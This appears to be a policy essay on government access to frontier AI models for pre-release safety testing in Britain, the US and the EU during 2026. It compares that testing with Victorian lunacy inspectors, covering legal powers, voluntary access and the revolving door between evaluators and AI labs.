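A short test tends to make a model look safer than it is, because a low score can mean that the testers ran out of time. Some methods also have a minimum length. An automated question set can run overnight, but researchers running a human uplift study have to recruit people and give them time to do the task. AISI's plan allowed two to four weeks for its light and standard rounds together, and several more for an intensive round. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for labs to show new models to the government 30 days before a wider release. That would be long enough for AISI's light and standard rounds, but an intensive round would probably run past the release date. A second government that had to wait for the first to finish might have no time to test before release.

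MPs raised the problem on 8 July 2026, when Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, gave evidence to the Commons Business and Trade Committee (transcript in *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Charlie Maynard, a committee member, said that AISI had not been able to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that it had only interim results from a compressed testing window for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models, pointed to the results in the companies' own safety documents, and offered the committee more detail.

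Both could be right, since AISI may have run a wide set of tests and still lacked time to follow up what it found. The problem Maynard raises about the final configuration is harder to fix with a longer testing window, because labs keep adjusting a model and its safeguards until shortly before release. The earlier an evaluator starts, the more time it has, but the less finished the product it tests.

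### Britain's access by consent

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Changing this would take legislation. In a written answer in October 2025, Narayan described AISI's testing as "voluntary collaboration" and said it had covered more than 30 models since November 2023 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

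By the summer of 2026 the arrangement had given Britain considerable access to frontier models. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Narayan told the Commons committee that AISI had evaluated all the recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He said no other country outside the United States had such access to these companies' closed models.

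People outside government have trouble checking statements like these. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether AISI had received the latest models of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government gave no "running commentary" on which models it could test, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Under this policy, the public learns that AISI did not get to test a model only if the lab, an official or a journalist reveals it.

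Narayan called Britain's access to the models "very tenuous" in his evidence to the Business and Trade Committee. He agreed with Maynard that Britain could not stop the models from being released, and added that it could not stop the open spread of capable Chinese models either. The same month, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited American restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest models as evidence that Britain might not be able to count on its allies for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

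### American agreements and American pressure

CAISSI also depends on agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first ones in 2024. In May 2026 the centre, then still called CAISI, announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes them as covering pre-deployment evaluations and other research. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that they also allow tests after release. A spokesperson told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. The Commerce Department had renegotiated them to match its secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan.

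The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, went further but made nothing compulsory. It promised a "voluntary process" for the 30-day preview and ruled out making it a "licensing regime", according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, explains that the US government would see a model before any other "trusted partner" and that a classified threshold would determine which models the process covered. The order therefore gave the US government access ahead of its allies about three months before AISI lost access.

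Ten days after the order, and three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a compulsory export-control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A speaker in the Lords debate said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to make the models unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers instead, because it could not easily comply any other way. RUSI traces the directive to concerns about technologies essential to national security and to a disagreement over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions.

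Later in June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to a memo reported by The Information and cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI executives said at a briefing that the voluntary framework in the order did not yet exist. By mid-July Constantin (2026) was reporting in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration dictated which companies could have the new models.

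On 4 August officials met technology leaders to finalise a review process. It would cover only closed models, which their developers tightly control, and it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Butcher describes as self-regulation, in line with Trump's argument that American developers should largely police themselves. A promise of self-regulation gives outside evaluators no right to test models. But the administration's position was already changing, and on 9 October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models.

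None of these measures gave CAISI a legal right to test a model. But the American government can restrict what a lab exports, and every lab saw what happened to Anthropic in June. A lab that agrees to a "voluntary" preview may do so partly to protect its foreign sales. The British government has no comparable power over American labs.

### The interruption of September and October 2026

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for approved partners, without first giving AISI access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic did let similar American organisations test the model. AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

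Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 for now, and that it was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that AISI tested OpenAI's new Astra model that same week. AISI therefore still had access to at least one lab. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

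On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from its Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, and neither company would comment.

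A senior American official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. This makes some sense if a model is good at finding flaws in software, because whoever has it first can find the flaws first, and defenders want time to repair them. The argument is weaker for models already on the market. AISI could presumably query Opus 5.5 like any other customer after 22 September, but it had lost the chance to test before the launch, and probably also the special versions and technical help that come with a lab's cooperation.

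The official's second reason was that the developers are American and that Washington had treated every new frontier model this way (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). But AISI had received Mythos and Fable before their release in June, and it had tested Astra three weeks before the official spoke. Both facts fit the stated policy if American testers had finished with those models first. If so, the policy had previously left AISI enough time to do its work, but in September it no longer did.

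Accounts differ on who made the decision about Mythos 5.1. Reports in early September presented it as Anthropic's choice. Butcher wrote in October that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing and that this prompted Anthropic to hold the model back. Politico described only a request, in a report published more than three weeks after the launch. Anthropic may have been following an earlier instruction, or anticipating one.

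The British government said little in public. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. Narayan lobbied the Americans privately, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to Butcher's summary of the report, AISI would again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). After the reversal, American developers could share models with Britain without displeasing the administration, but they were not obliged to.

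Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and nobody announced when the interruption began. For Mythos 5.1, it had started by 1 September, forty days before the Telegraph's report.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given the day after that report, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created an inspectorate for factories. Earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little, he said, because the state could not enforce them. He used the example to argue for building expert institutions like AISI, but it supports the case for legal powers at least as well, because the 1833 Act also gave the four factory inspectors a right to enter the mills. He was expected to announce amendments to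 a cybersecurity bill, but these concerned how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches and would not give AISI a right to test models.

### The European Union's legal powers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, many of the powers that AISI lacks. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the technical documentation the Act requires it to keep, and any other information needed to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, either when the documents do not settle whether the provider is complying or to investigate serious risks across the EU from the most capable models. The Commission can demand access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can appoint independent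 experts to do the testing.

A provider that refuses access, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. Its power on this point is stronger than that of the Commissioners in Lunacy, who could refuse a licence only in London.

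The Act also partly addresses the problem of models that nobody outside the lab knows about. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the Act's test for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. Labs plan their computing in advance, so the Commission can receive this notice before training ends. Asylums had to send the Commissioners a similar notice when they admitted a patient.

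But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and a model that a lab uses only for its own work may fall outside it. The powers to evaluate are therefore much better suited to models already on the market than to pre-deployment testing. Narayan told MPs in July that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States was using a statute to get models before release. The European powers took effect less than four weeks later, on 2 August 2026, and did not clearly change that.

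By early December the AI Office had held these powers for four months, so there was little practice to judge them by. The procedure usually begins with a dialogue and requests for documents. Outsiders could easily miss the first uses, because the Act does not require the Commission to publish the dialogue or the requests. The AI Office also still needs people who can carry out a demanding evaluation once it has the model. The six Commissioners similarly had a right to enter 949 institutions but too few people to make full use of it.

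### The case for voluntary access

In evidence to the Business and Trade Committee, Narayan defended the British system by arguing that it worked. The labs shared their models with AISI because they valued its skills, although none of them trained its models in Britain. He did not rule out legislation, but he wanted any change judged by whether it would improve on that result.

The pace of AI development supports his view. Anthropic and OpenAI together launched at least five models in the first 22 days of September 2026. An Act that listed particular forms of access might soon be out of date, and Parliament would take months to change it, whereas an evaluator and a lab can agree on a new kind of test in days.

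Evaluators also need help that is hard to compel. To test a model properly, they may need the lab's engineers to switch off classifiers, explain an odd result or fix a broken tool. A lab that wants the test to succeed will do this readily, but one that is merely obeying the law can supply a working connection and no further help. Labs are also more likely to talk openly about a weakness to people they expect to help repair it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should depend less on early access, but they still call AISI highly effective and credit its pre-deployment work with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

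The history of asylums gives this view some support. In 1856 asylum proprietors relied on the wording of the Act to resist showing the Commissioners their fees. A legal right of inspection can encourage those inspected to show only what the law requires. An evaluator working by consent can ask for anything that might be useful, and sometimes gets it.

The events of September still damaged Narayan's argument, because it rested on a result that was in doubt eleven weeks after Narayan made it. Relying on consent also gives a lab the most control when an evaluator most needs access, which is when the lab has something to hide or is under pressure from someone else. And a country can use both law and cooperation. The Commissioners had a legal right of entry and still relied on persuasion for most of what they achieved.

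### Testing a copy and getting through the door

AI evaluators have a large advantage over asylum inspectors because they can repeat their tests. They can put the same question to a model a thousand times, change one word and ask again, and start each test from an identical state, all from their own offices at any hour. An inspector at Hanwell could not repeat a day on the ward to see whether the attendants behaved differently when nobody was watching. Evaluators short of time can also run many copies of a test at once, as long as the lab allows them enough use of the model.

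This advantage is greatest when the evaluator holds the weights. If the evaluator can only query the model, it stays on the lab's computers, where the lab can see the tests and end them. Repetition also helps only with questions about the model. It doesn't reveal how a lab guards its weights, what it does with unreleased models, or whether its staff ignored a warning. To learn these things, an evaluator has to get inside the company or rely on what the company reports, which is much the same position a Commissioner was in when inspecting an asylum.

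The Commissioner could insist on entry, and even the College's weak commissioners of 1774 could have a keeper punished for refusing them. Anthropic broke no British law when it launched Mythos 5.1 without showing it to AISI, and AISI had no penalty to threaten. AISI regained access in roughly the way the Commissioners won over Guy's Hospital, by finding someone with influence to speak to someone else, though the Commissioners had legal backing while they negotiated.

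Asylum inspectors never had to deal with a foreign government. Every asylum they visited was in England or Wales, and if a proprietor disputed their powers, an English court or Parliament could settle the matter. A British law on AI testing could make a company that sells its models in Britain choose between showing a model to AISI and staying out of the British market, but it could not bind the White House. If an American order forbade the company to share the model, the company would probably obey its own government, and Britain would have to do without the model or let it in untested.

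## Do inspectors who come from the inspected, or move to them, go easier on them?

Asylum inspectors and AI evaluators both have to decide whether what they see is a fault. The people best able to decide have often worked for the organisations they are judging, and some would like to work there later. This movement of staff between an overseer and the bodies it oversees is called the revolving door. An inspector who used to run an asylum and one who hopes to get a job in one have different reasons to be lenient, though people often discuss them as a single problem. The Lunacy Commission hired many doctors from asylums and, as far as anyone has shown, lost none to them, but AI evaluators have to expect movement both ways.

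### Where the Commissioners came from

Mellett gives the careers of the 28 people who became salaried Commissioners between 1845 and 1900, twelve lawyers and sixteen doctors. By his count, seven of the doctors had run county asylums, and an eighth, William Rhys Williams, had been physician to Bethlem, the London hospital for the insane. He seems to include Frederick Needham among the seven, but Needham had run registered hospitals at York and Gloucester, not county asylums. None of the 28 came from private asylums. The Commissioners regarded the doctors there more as businessmen than as specialists in insanity.

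Doctors who had run asylums came late to the Commission. The Act of 1845 named three doctors: Thomas Turner, Henry Southey and John Hume, who had been the Duke of Wellington's physician. All three had visited asylums as Metropolitan Commissioners, but none had run one. Southey resigned within a month, and James Cowles Prichard, a Bristol doctor known for his writing on insanity, took his place.

When Prichard died in 1848, Shaftesbury recommended Samuel Gaskell, the superintendent of the county asylum at Lancaster, whose management had impressed him. Gaskell had abolished mechanical restraint there, which meant giving up chains, straps and similar devices. Three more doctors from Lancashire's county asylums followed him into the same seat. Mellett's biographical notes give these dates:

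| Commissioner | County asylum | Years in charge there | Years as a Commissioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Gaskell | Lancaster | 1840–48 | 1848–66 |
| John Cleaton | Rainhill | 1853–58 | 1866–93 |
| Thomas Rogers | Rainhill | 1858–88 | 1893 |
| John Wallis | Whittingham | 1878–93 | 1894–97 |

Men from Lancashire therefore held one of the three medical seats for almost half a century. Rogers took over Rainhill when Cleaton left it, and for 22 of Rogers's thirty years there Cleaton sat on the board that inspected him. Rogers then briefly succeeded Cleaton on the board. Mellett mentions no rule that kept a Commissioner away from an asylum he had once run, and the Commissioners took turns on the circuits, so Cleaton may well have inspected Rainhill. Nothing in Mellett's account suggests that Rainhill got favours. But a superintendent would have found it hard to criticise arrangements his inspector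 had left in place, and the inspector would have found it hard to judge them as an outsider would.

Most of the lawyers became commissioners in a different way. The Act of 1845 named three of the twelve, and five of the other nine had first served as the Commission's secretary, each for between five and ten years. They learned lunacy law by administering it, without working for an asylum. Mellett thinks this experience helped to balance the appointments of people who arrived knowing nothing.

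William Frere, a barrister appointed in 1878, was one of the inspectors who started out knowing nothing about insanity. L. S. F. Winslow, a private asylum owner related to Frere by marriage, recalled that Frere wrote to him as soon as he got the job: "I know nothing about the subject. Send me your book." Winslow published this in his memoirs more than thirty years later and may have embellished it. If it is true, a new inspector with no professional ties to the asylum business began by asking an asylum owner to teach him about insanity.

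Personal connections also influenced appointments. Mellett finds direct patronage by members of the Commission in three of the 28 appointments and infers patronage by high officials in six more. Doctors who criticized the Commission rarely objected to patronage when it benefited an asylum superintendent.

### The quarrel over Robert Nairne

Hume died in 1857, and the government replaced him with Robert Nairne, who had been physician to St George's Hospital in London and had no experience of asylums. It filled posts in Ireland and Scotland at about the same time. The asylum doctors' journal published an editorial in response, *The New Commissioners in Lunacy* (1857), which Mellett attributes to the journal's editor, John Bucknill. The editorial called the appointments "a heavy blow, and a great discouragement" to everyone practising in lunacy.

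The complaint was partly about careers. The editorial argued that superintendents did hard work on "small stipends" in the hope of winning one of the "legitimate prizes" of their profession. A seat on the Commission, one such prize, paid £1,500 a year plus travelling expenses, and the government had set the pay high enough to make up for the loss of a private practice. The argument shows that superintendents felt they had earned these posts, but it gives no reason to think patients would be better off if superintendents got them.

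The editorial also made a stronger argument, about competence. It asked how someone who had never spent twenty-four hours living in an asylum could tell "unavoidable misfortunes" from "reprehensible faults". A suicide might follow from an attendant's carelessness, or it might happen despite everything a good staff could do. An inspector who could not tell the difference would blame good asylums and excuse bad ones. The editorial predicted that inspectors from outside would have to rely on the superintendents they inspected to instruct them. Frere's request to Winslow, two decades later, largely fit that prediction.

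Nairne had reportedly claimed that knowing nothing about asylums left him free of prejudice. The editorial replied, "As if ignorance were the parent of impartiality."

The Irish appointment shows that an inspector who owes nothing to asylum superintendents may still not be independent, because he can be indebted to the government whose asylums he visits. On 21 July the MP for Belfast asked the government what experience Dr Hatchell, the new inspector, had with the insane. A minister answered that Hatchell had never held a post in an asylum, but had seen lunatics during nine years as surgeon to the Irish police. He had also trained, twenty-four years earlier, at a hospital connected with an asylum. The editorial pointed out that by this standard every former student of Guy's Hospital was qualified. It added that Hatchell had been household physician to the Lord Lieutenant, the head of the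 Irish government, who had appointed him inspector.

In Scotland the government paired an outsider, Dr Coxe, with W. A. F. Browne, the superintendent of the asylum at Dumfries. The journal welcomed Browne's appointment and dismissed Coxe as a duke's protégé.

The superintendents were right that running an asylum taught a doctor things that an inspector needed to know. It also taught him what superintendents considered normal. Someone who had managed a crowded ward with too few attendants would recognise a colleague's honest excuse, but might also accept one that a stranger would have questioned. The same experience produced both effects, so the government could not hire inspectors for their knowledge of asylums without also getting their tolerance.

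England settled on a mix of medical Commissioners from inside and outside the asylums. James Wilkes, one of them, told a parliamentary committee in 1877 that the general principle had been to appoint two doctors with practical experience in asylums and one who had practised as a physician, probably in London. The three medical seats fit this description from Nairne's appointment until 1889.

Nairne began as an outsider, but in 1861, four years after the editorial, the asylum doctors' association made him an honorary member. It had already given the same honour to Wilkes, whose reply of January 1857 the journal printed among its notices (*Military Lunatic Asylum*, 1857). Honorary membership was a courtesy, and it doesn't prove that either inspector became lenient. But Nairne spent 26 years as a Commissioner, far longer than many superintendents spent in charge of an asylum. By the end, visiting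 asylums and dealing with their doctors had probably shaped his judgement more than his time at St George's.

Eighteen of the 28 Commissioners held office for more than ten years, and eight of those for more than twenty. Shaftesbury told MPs in 1859 that the board had divided only once since it was founded, and he was pleased that the original members had kept up a "traditional policy", which they encouraged newcomers to share. A group that agrees for that long can stop questioning its own habits, whatever its members' backgrounds.

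### Were the former superintendents lenient?

It is difficult to test whether former superintendents were more lenient by comparing what they and other doctors on the Commission wrote about similar asylums. Until 1862 the law sent a doctor and a barrister to each asylum together, and their joint entries do not show which of them noticed a problem or argued for letting it pass. The evidence on leniency is therefore indirect, and it is mixed.

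The Commission thought well of county asylums before it hired anyone from them. It singled them out for special praise in its first report, which covered a period when none of its doctors had been a superintendent. Gaskell and his successors therefore can't have been the source of that opinion, though they may have strengthened it.

Wilkes admitted to MPs in 1859 that the Commission was lenient over licences. This leniency is also hard to blame on recruitment, because private proprietors held the licences and the Commission never recruited from among them. The proprietors did not feel they had friends on the Commission either. When Gaskell was appointed, only two private asylum doctors signed the address congratulating him in the asylum doctors' journal.

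Hiring superintendents also did not make the Commission popular with those still running asylums. By 1857 two of its three doctors, Gaskell and Wilkes, had come from asylums. In the same issue as its attack on Nairne, the journal printed a letter from a superintendent named Huxley, who doubted that patients would gain if the Commissioners took over the county justices' authority. Huxley was glad to report that his visiting committee had refused to change the asylum's system of night nursing because it considered this a medical question and wanted to leave it to him. At least some superintendents, then, did not see their former colleagues on the Commission as protecting them.

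Gaskell is good evidence for hiring insiders. His contemporaries thought him too diligent, and he had great practical knowledge. A superintendent might have hoped to persuade Nairne that chains were unavoidable, but he could hardly have hoped to persuade Gaskell, who had run a large county asylum without mechanical restraint.

Cleaton's record is worse. In 1873, according to Mellett, he gave a "blatantly dishonest" report on a case in Manchester, where a local authority had illegally committed a sane woman. The sources Mellett cites include an anonymous pamphlet and a book by one of the Commission's fiercest critics. Cleaton had once run an asylum in the same county and may have been covering for the asylum world he came from, but the authority that committed the woman was not his old asylum, and a Commissioner with no ties to Lancashire might have wanted to avoid the same embarrassment.

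The careers of other asylum doctors show how little a former job can predict. Andrews, reviewing *Masters of Bedlam*, a collective biography by Scull, MacKenzie and Hervey, describes several who moved between running asylums and overseeing them. Browne, the Dumfries superintendent whose appointment pleased the journal in 1857, spent thirteen years as a Scottish Commissioner. He opposed boarding insane people in ordinary homes instead of asylums, and allegedly wrote an anonymous attack on the practice in 1866. Bucknill had run the Devon county asylum and later became a Lord Chancellor's Visitor, an official who inspected the care of wealthy patients under a court's protection. He came to favour care in private homes and joined the critics of asylums.

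Both knew asylums from the inside, but they disagreed about whether most patients needed to be there. Browne is closer to what people usually fear from a former insider. He believed in the asylum itself and opposed the main alternative to it, so he could serve the asylums' interests without excusing cruelty or dirt.

The same book follows John Conolly, a superintendent of Hanwell, who began as a "stern critic of asylum treatment" and ended by defending private asylums. The biographers connect this change to his changing career. Andrews partly agrees, but he thinks they look too eagerly for selfish motives throughout the book. He makes the same objection to their explanation that asylum doctors felt "beholden" to the Lunacy Commission because they feared losing posts, licences, income and standing. Superintendents may also have thought the Commissioners were right.

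In either case, the inspected had reasons to please the inspectors, which is the reverse of capture. A superintendent who wanted a seat on the Commission had a further reason, because he could improve his chances by running an asylum that Shaftesbury admired, as Gaskell had done at Lancaster. Patients gained when Shaftesbury admired the right things. But the Commission therefore tended to recruit people who already shared its views and were unlikely to challenge its belief that the insane belonged in asylums.

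That belief lasted despite poor results. A hostile critic wrote in the 1860s that "asylums are the Commissioners' panacea". Mellett finds that pauper asylums cured hardly more of their patients in 1914 than in 1845. In asylums that took only paupers, recoveries were about 37 percent of admissions in 1844, and the rate for county asylums was about 34 percent in the decade to 1915. Asylums may have been admitting more incurable patients, so the figures don't show that treatment didn't improve. Still, an inspectorate less committed to asylums might have asked more often whether they worked.

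### What the Commissioners did afterwards

Very few Commissioners left for other work. Ten of the 28 died in office. Two retired in poor health after road accidents, and two after mental collapse. Six became honorary members of the Commission when they gave up their salaried posts. T. Clifford Allbutt left to become a professor at Cambridge. Mellett's notes on the other seven record no later post in an asylum either.

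Those notes are short, and many come from works like *Who Was Who*, which list public appointments, so they would probably miss an undisclosed share in the profits of a licensed house. A Commissioner would have had little reason to go back to running an asylum, because he would have given up a large salary, and a likely place on the board in retirement, for a harder job with lower standing. A wealthy family might, however, have tempted him with fees as a consultant.

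The closest case to a revolving door out of government involved Haydock Lodge, an asylum in Lancashire, and officials of the Poor Law Commission rather than the Lunacy Commission. The Poor Law Commission supervised the local guardians who decided whether insane paupers went to an asylum or stayed in the workhouse. In June 1846 a Bangor doctor, Owen Owen Roberts, petitioned the Commons about cruelty and neglect at Haydock Lodge, which took many patients from Wales. Hansard's *The Haydock Lodge Lunatic Asylum*, which reports a speech by the MP Thomas Wakley that year, quotes the petition's claim that people officially connected with the Poor Law Commission had set up the asylum as "a joint speculation".

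The Poor Law Commission found that one of its assistant secretaries, Coode, was the asylum's landlord and that a close relative of his held the lease, which it said it had not known. It considered the arrangement "not compatible with his office", and he resigned. The Home Secretary, Sir James Graham, however, told MPs that Coode's connection with the asylum was "not inconsistent with the due performance" of his duties (Hansard). By May 1847 an MP was describing Coode as the asylum's proprietor, which suggests that his interest had grown or was larger than he had first admitted (Hansard).

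The asylum's superintendent, Mott, had been an assistant poor-law commissioner until the end of 1842. The Poor Law Commission replied that, as far as it knew, the asylum had not existed when Mott left, and that it had no duty to ask what a former official did next. The reply did not mention Mott's other public post. Wakley told the Commons that Mott was still the poor-law auditor for the asylum's district, and so had an official role in checking local spending while he ran an asylum that depended on paupers' fees.

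The Lunacy Commissioners had no stake in Haydock Lodge, and they criticised Mott harshly. They reported that he had broken a "positive and solemn pledge" to the Lancashire justices and had become "most negligent", according to an MP who quoted their report in the Commons in 1847 (Hansard).

The Poor Law Commission learned of Coode's financial interest in Haydock Lodge only because a doctor complained about how the asylum treated his patients, so an employer who doesn't ask about such interests may not hear about them. An official with a share in a better-run asylum might never have attracted attention, so the case can't show how common these interests were. It does suggest that a former job matters less than a current income. Mott was no longer an assistant commissioner, but his audit post and his work at the asylum gave him opposing duties at the same time.

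### Evidence from Australian nursing homes

We can't use the careers of 28 Commissioners to distinguish the effect of an inspector's previous job from the effect of the job he hoped to get next, because so few of them had another job to move to. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) examined both effects among Australian nursing-home inspectors. Nursing homes are a reasonable comparison for asylums, since inspectors visit them to protect residents who may find it hard to complain or leave.

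Their data showed three distinct forms of capture:

- identification with the industry;
- sympathy with the particular problems that firms have in meeting the standards;
- a lack of toughness about enforcement.

Sympathy, loyalty to the industry and reluctance to punish are distinct, so an inspector can sympathise with a struggling nursing home and still be ready to punish it. Another inspector can dislike punishing anyone without feeling any loyalty to the industry.

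Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes to enforcement. Wanting a job in the industry later predicted the other two forms of capture, but past work in the industry did not.

The results suggest that an inspector's career plans matter as well as their previous employer. An official who has left the industry and will never go back may be a safer choice than one who has never worked in it but hopes to. The finding about toughness concerns senior managers in particular. Someone who has run a nursing home has had to answer for its failures, and may imagine being penalised in a way that a junior employee would not.

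These findings concern attitudes, which may differ from what inspectors write in their reports. An inspector who dislikes penalties may still record every fault. The link with career hopes also doesn't prove that the hopes caused the sympathy. Inspectors may want to join the industry because they already like it, in which case barring them from industry jobs would not make them less sympathetic. Some sympathy is also part of the work. An inspector who understands why a home can't meet a standard may be better at getting it to improve, so calling all such sympathy "capture" may exaggerate the harm.

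County superintendents were senior managers, so the Australian result suggests that former superintendents would be reluctant enforcers. The Lunacy Commission did prefer persuasion, but so did Shaftesbury and the lawyers, who had never run an asylum, and the Commission often lacked the power to do anything else. Its history is therefore consistent with the Australian finding but adds little to it. The absence of moves from the Commission to asylum jobs fits better, because inspectors who already had the best job in their field had little reason to go easy on asylums in the hope of being hired.

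### Staff who come from labs, and staff who may leave for them

For AI evaluators, the more attractive jobs are at the labs. In 1857, by contrast, asylum doctors were angry that the government had given a well-paid inspector's post to somebody else. An AI researcher in government can usually earn far more at a frontier lab, often partly in shares, and will find more computing power and newer models there. AISI can offer recruits privileged access to models, but a lab can give its own researchers models it has shown nobody else. The American centre, with a much smaller budget, is less able to compete.

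On the Australian evidence, inspectors moving to the inspected is more worrying than movement the other way. It is also hard to police. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (DeChiara and Schwarz, 2023) compares the revolving door with bribery. A bribe requires an explicit deal, which a whistleblower or investigator can expose. An official who hopes for a job only needs to see how a company has treated earlier officials. The company doesn't have to promise anything, so there may be no evidence for anti-corruption investigators to find.

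A nursing-home inspector who offended one owner could look for work with many others, but an AI evaluator who wants to work on the most capable models has only a few possible employers, and they are the companies whose models the evaluator tests.

But the hope of a job at a lab could make an evaluator stricter in the technical part of the work. Labs employ people to find weaknesses in their own models, so an evaluator who gets past a difficult safeguard has shown a skill that a lab would pay for. A rival lab may be especially glad to hire the person who found a competitor's flaw.

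An evaluator's career hopes and duties are more likely to conflict over the lab's own conduct. An evaluator who complains publicly about a late or incomplete version of a model, presses for training records, or reports that managers ignored a warning is not demonstrating a skill that labs want to hire for. Tests of a finished model also can't answer questions about the lab's conduct, and evaluators depend most on persistence to answer them. If career hopes affect AI evaluators, the effect may be easier to find in what they decline to ask for than in their test scores. Comparing the scores of evaluators who later joined labs with the scores of those who did not could miss it entirely.

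Hiring evaluators from the labs raises a milder concern. AISI uses its senior staff's lab experience to attract recruits. The nursing-home study suggests looking at what these people did at the labs. Someone who trained or tested models has knowledge that AISI needs and few past decisions to defend, but someone who decided when models were safe enough to release may find it harder to criticise another company for a similar decision. The Rainhill problem can also arise if an evaluator tests a model whose safeguards she helped to design. AISI is large enough to assign somebody else, which was much harder for the Lunacy Commission because it had three doctors for the whole country.

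A researcher who leaves a lab but keeps shares in it still stands to lose money if a bad test result delays a release. In the Haydock Lodge case, the Poor Law Commission neither asked about its staff's investments nor thought it should follow what they did after leaving. To avoid repeating this, an evaluator's employer would need to know about any shares the evaluator holds, shares still to come under an old contract, and talks with a lab about a future job. A compulsory wait before joining a lab would deal only with jobs, and a former employee with shares in a lab could profit from leniency without going back.

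DeChiara and Schwarz also warn that closing the revolving door has drawbacks. In AI, one clear drawback is that many good researchers would not spend two years in government if they had to give up the chance of working at a lab. The government would be left with people who did not want to work at labs and people whom labs did not want, and it could not easily tell them apart.

### Working with the labs on research

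An evaluator can also become close to a lab without anyone changing jobs. AISI does research as well as testing, and the American agreements of May 2026 cover both. Joint research lets government staff study methods and models that they could not otherwise study. It also gives them and the lab a shared interest in the project's success, and perhaps in publishing a paper that the lab could delay.

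The Commissioners in Lunacy had a similar mixture of duties. Counties had to send them the plans for new asylums, and the Home Secretary decided whether to approve the plans on the Commissioners' advice. The Commissioners also issued suggestions for the site, structure and layout of asylums and circulated model rules for running them. They were firm in this work. When Middlesex wanted to build more accommodation near the Hanwell asylum, which the Commissioners already thought too large, they got the Home Secretary to withhold his consent until the magistrates moved the project to the east of the county. They also made Surrey change its plans for an addition at Wandsworth.

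The Commissioners had to inspect asylums built to plans they had approved years earlier. If a design was bad, a frank report would have reflected badly on them as well as on the county. An AI evaluator has the same problem after helping a lab repair a safeguard, because the next test of the safeguard is partly a test of the evaluator's own advice. The help benefits the lab and its customers, but the people who suggested the repair are poorly placed to judge whether it worked. The evaluator can avoid this by having different staff do the retest.

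This tie is probably weaker than the hope of a job, since a salary lasts longer than a shared project. But it is harder to avoid, because an evaluator who refused to discuss repairs with labs would take away one of their main reasons for cooperating.

### Can evaluators do without former insiders?

The best argument for hiring evaluators from labs is that very few other people know how to build and test a frontier model. Former insiders may also know what to ask for, because someone who has worked on training runs knows that earlier versions of a model exist, what kinds of internal tests staff run on them, and which records they keep. If a lab says it can't switch off a classifier for a test, a former engineer may know whether that is true. An outsider might accept the answer, or might not think to make the request at all.

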